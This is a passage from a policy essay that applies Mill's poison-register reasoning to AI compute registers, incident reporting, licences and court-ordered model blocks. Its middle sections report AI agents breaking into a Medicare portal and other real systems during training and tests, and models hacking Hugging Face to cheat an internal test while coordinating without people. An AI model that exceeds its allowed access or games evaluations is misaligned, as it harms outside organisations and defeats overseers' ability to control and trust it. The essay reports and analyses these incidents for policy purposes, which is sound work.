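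The first filter still needs regular adjustment. In a 2025 forecast, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10²⁶. A threshold that at first covered a few giant companies could end up covering many ordinary ones. They estimated that a threshold that rises with the largest training run so far would cover a much steadier number of models, about 14 to 16 new ones a year.

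The problem with a rising threshold is that a model that can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become safe when somebody else trains a bigger one, just as arsenic stayed poisonous after druggists began selling prussic acid. A rising threshold suits a law meant to keep officials informed about the newest models, but a law meant to prevent a particular harm should base its threshold on the ability to cause that harm.

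Lawmakers have partly provided for this. The Commission can change the EU's threshold and can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if it is capable enough. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model does not belong in the category. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the definitions in SB 53. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify this. The law also states that smaller or less advanced models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need another law.

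The European power to designate individual models is the best answer to a case like DeepSeek's, but developers lose some of the certainty that a threshold gives them. A small developer could stay well below 10²⁵ FLOP and still be given the duties of a large one. Publishing the tests that lead to a designation would reduce that risk, since developers could then run them before release.

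## When recording a purchase is not enough

A reporting threshold gives officials information about a model, but neither it nor a register of buyers stops the model from doing damage. Someone could therefore accept everything Mill says about arsenic and still reject the same remedy for AI.

1. A register hinders crime only by making detection and punishment more likely.
2. Some harms from AI could be too large to repair afterwards.
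3. Some of the people who might cause them do not fear punishment.
4. Other harms may have no criminal behind them at all.
5. A register therefore cannot be the main safeguard against such harms.

### How strong the premises are

Mill's register works only through detection and punishment, but a cloud company can read its records during a training run and switch off the chips. False alarms are also less of a problem than they were with arsenic. If 30 companies rent enough chips to train a leading model and officials review each company once a year, a test that wrongly flags 1% of honest buyers will produce about one false alarm every three years.

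It is harder to say what the officials should look for. A careful company and a reckless one may rent the same chips for the same number of weeks and truthfully give the same purpose. To tell them apart, an official has to know how each company tests and contains its models, which a record of purchases does not show. The official then needs the authority to stop a run. Early warning is a good reply to the objection, but it requires this information and authority in addition to a register.

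Death by arsenic is also irreparable, yet Mill preferred a register to a ban. The premise must therefore mean that one failure could be so bad that no number of successes would make up for it, as with an engineered epidemic. The evidence for this is mostly about what models could do. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that its Astra model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and the company paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security. OpenAI presumably takes the danger seriously if it delayed its own work, though a cyberattack is less grave than an engineered epidemic.

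Suicide bombers and laboratories under a hostile state's protection do not fear punishment, but they still want to succeed. The risk that a cloud company will cut off their access partway through could therefore deter them. This deterrent works only while someone can still intervene, so it applies to rented chips but not to model weights the attacker has already downloaded.

### Agents without a criminal user

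The best evidence that harm can occur without a criminal comes from 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as visiting websites and running programs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, Canberra time, the agent was researching medical spending when it tried and failed to reach non-public data at a government health institute. It then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

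OpenAI later told the agency in charge that the agent had also read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. It found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the company's models accessed government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. No customer was involved, and the agent's task was ordinary.

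Something similar was behind the July attack on Hugging Face. The OpenAI models that broke in were reportedly searching for information that would let them cheat on an internal test, and Fortune reports that they worked together through message boards without human involvement.

Other companies had the same trouble. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models entered real systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. In a separate case, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body and about as respectable a user as one could find, deliberately left internet access on while testing whether Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of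 the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

Some incidents were trivial. In *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face*, Ortutay (2026) describes how Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website while practising tasks on randomly selected pages, and the tip ended up as spam.

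A register of buyers would have added almost nothing in the Medicare case. It might have shown how many chips OpenAI had obtained, when, and that they were for training and testing models. That entry would have been accurate, but it would have given an official reading it in May no reason to visit. After the breach, investigators would have learned nothing from it that OpenAI had not already admitted.

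A different register, listing the internet addresses that each company's agents use, might help when no company comes forward. Ortutay reports that agents made crude and apparently unsuccessful attempts to hack Library and Archives Canada in May and June. The research lab Transluce noticed that the tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but it would not confidently blame OpenAI. With such a list, a victim would at least know whom to ask. The list would work less well for an agent that had escaped from its test environment and was using somebody else's machine.

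Punishment can still deter the developer when the user is innocent or does not exist. OpenAI has money and a reputation to lose, and a fine for carelessness would give it a reason to contain its agents better. But such a fine would not require a register of buyers, since everyone knows who trained the model.

### What a duty to report would have changed

The Australian government learned of the breach almost three months after it happened. The dates come from Information Age.

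| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency in charge | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The news has reached the Prime Minister's office | 92 |

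If OpenAI had been required to tell the government within 72 hours of discovering a breach, the government would have heard by 15 August, 26 days before the email. The requirement would not have affected the first 54 days, because OpenAI apparently found the breach only when it reviewed billions of past training and evaluation runs.

A good reporting law would also name the office that receives the report. OpenAI wrote to an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public, and nobody there noticed the message for almost 36 hours. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Australian lawmakers that staff had seen the breach as "a technical situation" and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. He agreed that staff should have gone directly to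 government officials, and said OpenAI would now report such incidents immediately.

California's existing law would not have filled the gap. Mission Local reports that the governor's own officials said SB 53 did not apply to the Hugging Face attack, and LawAI, a legal research group, thought OpenAI might have had no legal duty to disclose it. Amendments to the bill help explain why. They limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to an analysis for the California Assembly. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that companies do not have to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a specific and substantial danger, even if it results from a catastrophic risk. This spares them from reporting every false alarm. But early warning depends on reports of near misses, which officials will not get if companies only have to report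 serious harm after it happens. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it after the attack.

Prompt reports might also have prevented later incidents. The earliest of Anthropic's four cases happened in January, but the company did not find it until August. In May, Google's Gemini hacked three companies during tests run by Irregular, a start-up that Ortutay also links to the earlier disclosures. If Anthropic had noticed the January case at once and told other developers, they might have checked their own test environments before May. However, the same fault may not have caused both incidents.

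A duty to report would not have been enough there either, because Anthropic did not know it had anything to report. Anthropic says its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the January case. It later searched about 481 million, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that might have involved internet access. The larger search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Developers therefore need a duty to search as well as to report. They also need to keep the transcripts, a kind of preappointed evidence that Mill's register lacks, because transcripts record what the agent did and not only who obtained it.

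### How the stakes change the choice

Even a good reporting law fails to prevent some harm, and whether that is acceptable depends on the size of the harm. Suppose 10,000 lawful buyers each gain 50 from an article and lose 0.50 by registering. Five other people would each use it to commit an offence that does *H* of harm to society. A register stops 40% of the offences, so three still happen. A ban stops 80%, so one still happens, but the lawful buyers gain nothing.

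Register: 10,000 × (50 − 0.50) − 3*H* = 495,000 − 3*H*

Ban: 0 − *H*

The ban does better when 2*H* is more than 495,000, or when each offence costs more than 247,500. If an offence costs 10,000, the register leaves society 475,000 better off than the ban. If it costs a million, the ban is better by about 1.5 million.

This sum is only an illustration, since Mill's double test does not add up gains and losses. On Riley's reading, no total could justify taking the article away from its lawful buyers, a conclusion that is easier to accept for arsenic than for something that could start an epidemic.

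The weakest assumption is that a ban stops 80% of offences. When American states restricted cold medicine, imported methamphetamine replaced the home-made kind. Model weights are easier to smuggle than a drug.

| Share of offences the ban stops | Extra offences it prevents, compared with the register | The ban does better once each offence costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 247,500 |
| 60% | 1 | 495,000 |
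| 45% | 0.25 | 1,980,000 |
| 40% or less | None | Never |

The assumption that the register stops 40% of offences is also doubtful. If the five offenders do not fear punishment and the register stops only 5% of their offences, a ban that stops 80% does better once each offence costs more than 132,000. For the worst harms, the number of offenders is also a guess. If there is only a one in 1,000 chance that even one buyer intends such harm, the original figures of 40% and 80% favour a ban only when the offence costs more than about 1.2 billion. An epidemic could easily cost that much, but most crimes could not.

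The case for a ban also depends on the other options available. Suppose a licence costs each applicant 5, wrongly refuses 2% of honest applicants and stops 75% of offences. It leaves lawful buyers with a total of 440,000 and lets 1.25 offences through. The licence then does better than the register if an offence costs more than about 31,400, and the ban does better than the licence only if an offence costs more than 1.76 million. Comparing a register only with a ban therefore makes the ban look more attractive than it is.

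### Stopping a crime that someone is preparing

Mill allows more than a register, because he would let anyone stop a person who is "evidently preparing to commit a crime". If a customer asks a model how to release a pathogen in a particular railway station, the AI company can refuse, close the account and call the police, all without a new licensing law.

This rule fits runaway agents less well, because there may be no criminal directing an agent that breaks into a hospital's server. Mill's example of the unsafe bridge is more useful. He says someone may seize a man about to step onto it if there is no time to warn him, because liberty consists in doing what one desires and the man does not desire to fall into the river. OpenAI did not want its agent in the Medicare portal either. A cloud company that cut the agent off would hardly have infringed OpenAI's liberty, and would also have protected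 Australia. But this works only if someone is watching the agent at the time. Kwon told the Australian lawmakers that OpenAI was introducing an "immediate intervention" system for agents capable of unauthorised actions.

Neither example covers training a powerful model. A company that rents 100,000 chips is not evidently preparing a crime. Unlike the man on the bridge, it usually knows what it is doing and wants to continue.

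### Tools with no other use

Mill would also ban a poison that people used only for murder. The closest case in AI is a tool made to produce child sexual abuse material. In February 2025 the British government introduced the Crime and Policing Bill, with a clause making it an offence to create, possess or distribute such a tool, punishable by up to five years in prison.

It would be absurd to keep a register of people who download an open-weight image model that has been further trained on abuse images until it reliably produces more of them. They have no lawful purpose to record, so a ban would not burden honest users. Harm to others is also easy to show where the training images or the output depict real children.

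Mill's wording is stricter than the British clause, however, because he describes an article that people *never* use for anything except murder. Even an abuse-image generator might help researchers build a detector. The government dealt with a related problem in November 2025, when it proposed letting authorised organisations test whether AI models can produce such images. A ban with a narrow exception for testers seems faithful to Mill's reasoning, since it leaves the few legitimate users alone.

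The clause also depends on what a tool was made or adapted for, whereas Mill looks at how people use it. A tool's purpose and its use can differ. Arsenic that a murderer has prepared to poison his wife could also kill rats, and a general image model whose developer had only respectable aims may still produce abuse images if its safeguards are poor. Mill's rule would not allow a ban on that model, because millions of people use such models for harmless pictures, but it would allow precautions that hardly affect those users, such as requiring the developer to test the model and keep abuse images out of its training data.

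The argument for banning single-purpose tools does little to support banning frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, because they have a huge number of lawful uses. The case for restricting them has to rest on the size of the possible harm.

### Licences, a halt or registration

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate in May 2023 that he favoured an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licences. Supporters of licensing have a good argument in Mill's *On Liberty*, which treats a publican's "incapacity" to prevent trouble as no less a reason to withdraw the licence than "connivance" in it. A developer whose agents keep breaking into other people's computers seems to be in much the same position as a publican who means well but cannot keep order. Such a licence would burden a few rich companies but not their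 customers.

A licence would have to cover more than a model's release. As LawAI points out, OpenAI's models harmed an outsider before the company had finished testing them, so a licence that began at release would have come too late. A regulator would also need to know how to test models safely, which the companies were still learning in 2026. A licence with poor conditions could reassure the public without making anyone safer.

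Those who want a halt think no licence condition is good enough yet. In October 2025, a public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. If the first serious mistake might be impossible to recover from, regulators cannot rely on learning from it to write better conditions.

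They could find some help in Mill's argument, in the same chapter, against enforcing a contract by which a man sells himself into slavery. Mill objects that the man gives up all future use of his liberty in a single act, and writes that "It is not freedom, to be allowed to alienate his freedom". If a machine could permanently take control away from people, building it might resemble such a sale, made on behalf of everyone else. This goes well beyond anything Mill had in mind, and it depends entirely on how likely such a machine is. But he did treat an irreversible loss of liberty as special, and a halt on new models would let people keep using the existing ones. The main loss would be the discoveries that better models might have led to, including new medicines.

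A halt to training would also need a register, because officials cannot enforce a limit unless they know who has the chips. People who think registration is far too weak therefore still have a reason to want it first. Companies can pause briefly without any law. Ortutay reports that OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models in September 2026 and delayed the release of another, but it could resume whenever it liked.

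The argument that registration is enough is convincing for a student who rents a few chips or a hospital that runs a model to read scans, but less so for the largest developers. None of these incidents is known to have injured anyone. The companies found most of the break-ins themselves, disclosed them and changed their methods, and ordinary laws against hacking and negligence still apply. Heavier rules would burden lawful users, while the catastrophe they are meant to prevent may never come. But Australia did not learn of the breach until OpenAI had looked for it and decided to disclose it, and small accidents are poor evidence of how bad a large one could be.

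### A court test for blocking a model

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model's release or use without requiring every developer to get permission first. According to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. It would also have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Only the Commerce Department could seek a block, and it would have to persuade a federal court.

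*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the outside evaluators who check the model. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model. This omission is strange because the purpose of a block is to prevent that harm.

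The word "imminent" is close to Mill's "evidently preparing", and Mill would recognise the way the draft protects lawful users. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defends it by saying that a court should apply a meaningful standard because the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse. He accepts that the standard must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. But Mill would let even a private person step in immediately when the danger is evident, whereas the draft requires the government to go to court first.

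Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that the government should block a dangerous model first and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI cannot be undone. Cimino had compared the draft with emergency powers over unsafe workplaces, but Mowshowitz notes that even under those powers, a court can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He also says the government had already blocked one Anthropic model, Fable 5, in an ad hoc way that damaged relations with allies. He argues that a formal power that could be challenged quickly in court would be better.

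A temporary block makes sense when the stakes are very high. Suppose that stopping a model for 14 days costs its developer and users $200 million and would certainly prevent any disaster. The block is worthwhile if the chance of a $1 billion disaster is above 20%. If the disaster would cost $100 billion, the threshold falls to 0.2%, even though hardly anyone would call a disaster that unlikely imminent. The block could lapse after the 14 days unless a court had confirmed it, so a weak suspicion could never justify more than a short delay.

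None of the agent incidents of 2026 seems to have come near the draft's threshold. The government could not have used this power to make OpenAI stop running the agent that entered the Medicare portal, even if it had known about the breach the same day. Cimino says the figures in the threshold came from California law and that it is probably time to reconsider them.

The department would also need evidence to show the court. Under the draft, outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, which is a long time for a risk of that kind. The evaluators could certify themselves, and the developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The rival FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026, would hold evaluators to outside standards, a much lighter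 measure than licensing every model. Without such standards, the government might have to seek an emergency order based on the report of an evaluator the developer had chosen for being lenient.

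## The abuse of preventive powers

Mill worried that officials would use preventive powers too freely, though too little evidence may instead stop a government from acting in time. Registers can also go wrong in ways he did not discuss.

### How precautions spread

If the state may record who buys chips because chips help some criminals, then by the same argument it may record who buys the electricity that runs them and the textbooks that explain them, with no clear place to stop. Zedner (2010), in *Pre-crime and pre-punishment*, warns against trying to identify criminals before they have committed an offence. Zedner cites a British law against preparing for terrorism, under which buying a map, a railway timetable or a computer manual can be enough for a life sentence. The prosecution must at least prove that the buyer intended terrorism. A register covers buyers whatever they intend, so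 its only limits are the articles and quantities on its list.

The reach of a reporting rule can grow without anyone deciding to expand it. American banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 since the early 1970s. GAO, the federal auditor, calculated that adjusting this threshold for inflation would have raised it to about $73,000 by 2023. In that fiscal year, banks and other businesses filed 20.8 million of these reports, many of them for amounts below the adjusted threshold. A fixed FLOP threshold would also cover more activity over time.

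A second danger is that officials use a record for something other than its original purpose. The American tax authority had long encouraged immigrants without legal status to file returns, and assured them that the information was confidential. In April 2025 it agreed to share addresses with immigration officials, and it later supplied about 47,000. A federal judge halted the sharing in November, but people who had filed honestly years earlier could not withdraw their addresses. A list of everyone who rents compute would interest tax inspectors and immigration officials as well as the police.

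Officials who have the power to refuse a sale can also bargain over it. In August 2025 the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China, in return for export licences. The payment did nothing to reduce any danger the chips posed to national security, and if they posed none, it is hard to see why the sales needed a licence. A register gives officials much less to bargain with, because a buyer who signs it can have the article.

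Finally, established firms can comply more easily than newcomers. GAO studied 11 American banks and found that the costs of complying with anti-money-laundering law were about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest in 2018, but less than 1% at each of the three largest. A large firm may therefore come to support a rule it would not have asked for. Some firms do ask for such rules, as British pharmacists did when they wanted to stop grocers from selling poisons.

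### Preventive justice

Criminal law has well-known protections against wrongful punishment, such as a fair trial and the presumption of innocence. In *Preventive Justice*, Ashworth and Zedner (2014) consider what should restrain the state when it acts before a crime. They start from the state's duties to protect people from harm and to treat them justly, which includes respecting their rights as individuals. Carvalho (2015), in *Review of Preventive justice*, explains that they think the duty to protect usually takes priority, and that they want clear principles to correct the balance. They trace prevention back to the beginnings of the modern state, discussing Bentham and Mill, and do not regard it as a recent departure from liberal government.

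Most of the measures they examine, such as detaining people who seem dangerous, are far harsher than signing a book. Their approach is still useful for registers if we separate recording a purchase from what officials do afterwards. Requiring reasonable suspicion before a buyer signs would abolish the register, because nobody could show it against every buyer. But the state should have to prove more as the burden on the buyer increases. An official can reasonably be required to give grounds for reading one person's entries, and should need evidence and face an appeal when refusing a sale.

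Carvalho has two main criticisms of the book. The first is that it extends the principles of punishment to prevention without asking whether they work well in punishment itself. The second is that it gives too little attention to how prevention draws support from liberal ideas, including respect for liberty. The second criticism applies to poisons too. A poisoner who kills someone takes away all of that person's liberty, so a defender of the register can appeal to liberty as sincerely as a critic can.

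### What banks' reports achieve

Banks have been checking their customers for decades. In the 2023 fiscal year, American financial firms sent the Treasury about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports.

It is hard to say how many are useful. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 of them about their work in 2017.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Alerts that staff reviewed | About 16 million |
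| Suspicious activity reports filed | About 640,000 |
| Reports that brought a follow-up from law enforcement, at the median bank's rate of 4% | About 25,600 |

On these figures, roughly one alert in 600 led to a follow-up. The banks spent $2.4 billion on compliance, or about $94,000 per follow-up. That figure overstates the cost, because the money also paid for other duties, such as reporting cash transactions and enforcing sanctions, and it understates the benefit, because investigators can search the reports without contacting the bank. GAO surveyed six federal law enforcement agencies and estimated that 72% of their investigators, analysts and prosecutors had used bank reports between 2015 and 2018. The reports therefore seem to help people who already have a suspect, as the cold medicine logs did, but they are a very inefficient way to find one.

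Banks file so many reports because the penalties are lopsided. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 to failures in its controls and agreed to pay about $3 billion. A needless report costs a bank almost nothing by comparison, so it makes sense to file when in doubt.

The same incentive leads banks to close accounts. If a customer brings in $100 a year and a proper investigation costs $500, the cheapest response to a suspicion is to close the account. British banks closed about 343,000 accounts in 2021–22, up from 45,000 five years earlier, according to the Financial Conduct Authority. Many of these closures were surely justified, but customers often could not find out whether theirs was, because telling someone about a report to the authorities can be a crime.

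In the best-known British case, Coutts decided to close the account of the politician Nigel Farage. He obtained internal papers showing that the bank had discussed his political views as well as its commercial reasons. The regulator then reviewed other firms' account closures from the year to June 2023 and found none that were mainly political. Political closures therefore look rare, though the review relied on the firms' own reports. A more common problem is that ordinary customers lose their accounts and never learn why.

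A cloud company would behave much the same way if it faced a large fine for every dangerous customer it missed. It would drop small foreign laboratories and keep large companies that pay for compliance teams. Penalties for failing to check and record a customer are safer than penalties for misjudging the customer's intentions.

### Security powers and AI companies

The clearest recent disputes between governments and AI companies involved powers to exclude, and none started with a register. American officials had already used government purchasing to influence what models say. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality".

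In February 2026 Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government designated the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic had refused to back down over its concerns about mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones, Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The label lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and ban it from defence work.

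Courts have disagreed about this. In August Rita Lin, a judge in California, called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). She said officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different rule. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing military work. The dissenting judge replied that openly enforcing restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers.

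An army has good reason to avoid a supplier it does not trust. But if Lin is right about the motive, officials punished a critic with a power meant to keep out saboteurs. Her ruling also came about six months after the dispute began, and a smaller company might not have survived the wait.

In June, the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) notes that this came ten days after Trump signed an order making federal vetting of new models voluntary. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the danger, and the company had to disable both models for all its customers to be sure of complying.

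Anthropic believed that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company said the technique had found only minor flaws, which other public models could find too. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so, and outsiders could not check the government's reasons because it had not published any.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for future models, and report malicious activity. The department said it could reimpose the controls if the company did not keep these commitments. Fable's users had lost access for more than two weeks, and the agreement gave officials influence over models that did not yet exist.

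Anthropic had already begun keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around its safeguards. Once it had agreed to report malicious activity, the same data could become evidence for the state. That use is fairly close to the data's original purpose, but it came from a private bargain rather than a law. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* tells AI companies to consider whether they need controls to establish their users' nationality. If Anthropic had known its users' nationalities in June, it might have kept serving Americans, so having fewer records may have led to a wider ban. But a record of nationality would also make it easier to exclude foreigners next time.

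OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners that same month, at the government's request. A company will find such a request hard to refuse when it has just seen a competitor lose its best models overnight.

VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the National Security Agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of the caution behind it. Even someone who wants strict licensing should dislike the secrecy, because developers cannot fix faults that officials will not describe, and voters cannot tell whether those officials are stopping dangerous models or disfavoured companies.

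### The request to pause cryptography research

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and told the US government. The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked both companies some weeks earlier to halt this research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). According to VandeHei, officials feared that China might steal the work, and it is unclear whether every company paused.

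In their public reply on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced no pause. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also defended the research, arguing that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to replace the system and that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making the same discovery. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

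If the reports are right, the request was still a mild use of power. The companies could apparently say no, nobody lost a product, and a published method for breaking common encryption could do enormous damage. The objection is more that the request came from the NSA. The agency protects American communications but also breaks foreign codes, so it may gain from a weakness that stays secret. A small team working closely with the NSA would give it early knowledge of such weaknesses and some control over who else learns of them.

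The request could also discourage disclosure. If a third company finds a similar weakness next year, it is more likely to tell the government promptly and clearly if it expects thanks and practical help than if it expects to lose its research programme. A legal duty to report would make silence riskier, but it would work better if the law also specified what officials could do with the report.

The burden may also fall on outside researchers. A university cryptographer who tests ciphers may find that the companies' models now refuse to help. The companies would be refusing out of their own caution, and no court would review their decisions.

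### The case against registration

Many critics of AI regulation think that a register is the first step towards letting a few powerful institutions control a general-purpose technology. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, made an early version of this argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that a developer cannot guarantee the safety of a general-purpose model any more than a manufacturer can guarantee what people will do with a computer. A law that requires such a guarantee would therefore have to keep complete models from the public, while governments and the largest companies would still have them. In his view, rules inspired by a fear of concentrated power would make the problem worse, and the law should punish harmful uses while leaving development open.

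In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and later work, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument against policies that try to limit how many people have powerful AI, such as licences to build models and bans on open weights. They argue that these policies are difficult to enforce as the necessary knowledge spreads and costs fall, so governments would need ever more intrusive measures. If the policies succeeded, society would depend on a handful of suppliers, and a fault in one could affect everybody. They would rather make society resilient by strengthening the defences that attackers have to overcome. They also support giving governments better information, including incident reports, so their argument counts against licences much more than against reporting duties.

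Libertarians add that computing is something people do with their own property and, often, their own thoughts. Montana accepted a version of this argument in April 2025, when it enacted a "right to compute". Its government may restrict the private use of computing for lawful purposes only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. This standard is probably stricter than Mill's test of material impediment.

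There is also a case for anonymity. The 2024 American cloud proposal would have required an Iranian dissident with a small website on an American server to give their name to a company whose records hackers might steal. In 1995 the US Supreme Court struck down an Ohio law that required names on campaign leaflets. Ohio had defended the law as a way to prevent fraud and libel, but the Court called anonymity a shield against the tyranny of the majority and cited *On Liberty*.

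Defenders of registration can answer much of this. A check that starts at tens of millions of chip-hours does not affect the dissident or a programmer who downloads an open model at home, and it need not examine anyone's code. A good record can also reduce the need for heavier rules, because officials who know which customer is dangerous have less reason to cut off a whole country. Egan and Heim preferred such checks to a complete ban on Chinese access.

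Critics can still reply that once the checking system exists, a legislature may lower the threshold after the next frightening incident. This seems to be their strongest point. It does not show that registration at the present threshold is wrong, but defenders should say in advance what would have to change before they would support a lower one.

### Who keeps the book

In Mill's proposal, the seller keeps the poison register, but Mill does not say who may inspect it or on what terms. Modern registers differ considerably on this.

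| Arrangement | What officials see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Seller keeps the record and may object before opening it | Entries they can justify asking for | Los Angeles hotels since 2015 |
| Seller keeps the record and must open it on demand | Any entry an officer wants | Los Angeles hotels before 2015 |
| Seller reports suspicious customers | Entries the seller selects | American banks |
| Officials can search the whole record | Everything | Mississippi's cold medicine log |

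The Los Angeles hotels closely parallel Mill's druggists. A city rule made them record each guest's name, address, car and time of arrival, keep the record for 90 days, and show it to any police officer who asked. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Supreme Court left the record-keeping duty in place, but held that a hotel must have a chance to object to an inspection before a neutral decision-maker. The Court feared that officers could otherwise use repeated inspections to harass a hotel or its guests.

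This protects the hotel more than the guest. An earlier decision, *United States v. Miller* (1976), held that bank customers have no constitutional right to privacy in the bank's records about them. A cloud company that depends on government contracts may not want to fight for a customer it hardly knows, so the customer should also be able to object, at least after the investigation has ended.

American telephone records show that how far a search may extend matters as much as whether the state or the seller keeps the register. For years the NSA collected records of most Americans' calls in bulk. A federal oversight board reported in 2014 that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015 and left the records with the telephone companies, from which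 the NSA could request them with a court's approval. In 2017 the NSA had only 40 targets but received 534 million records, some of them duplicates, because each order also covered the target's contacts and the people they called.

Under the AI reporting laws in Europe, California and New York, information goes directly to the state, but the reports mostly describe large companies and their models. A central list of everyone who had asked a model about explosives or abortion would be a much greater threat to liberty.

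Leaving records with sellers makes it harder to notice a developer who splits one training run among three cloud companies. As a compromise, each company could send a central office only a code number, the dates and the chip-hours for each of its largest customers. The office could add up the chip-hours and ask for a name only if the sum exceeded the threshold.

### Safeguards

Recording only what an investigator is likely to need limits the reuse of records, because nobody can misuse a home address that the seller never collected. It also saves small firms some work. The June directive is a warning that a missing field can lead officials to act more broadly, but collecting everyone's nationality in case of another such order would not be worth it.

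Leaving records with the seller also limits reuse, since officials have to ask for each entry and somebody outside the government knows that they asked. This arrangement needs a rule for what happens to the records when a seller closes. American law forbids a central federal register of gun owners and leaves sales forms with the dealers, but dealers that go out of business send theirs to the federal firearms bureau. By 2021 the bureau had more than 900 million such records, though it could not search them by name.

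Requiring a warrant to search the register helps prevent both reuse of its records and favouritism, because an official must persuade a judge that a particular search has a proper purpose. This safeguard is weaker when the judge hears only from the official. The secret court that approves American intelligence surveillance rejected 11 of nearly 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012, though it required changes to others before approving them. An independent lawyer arguing for the customer would strengthen the safeguard.

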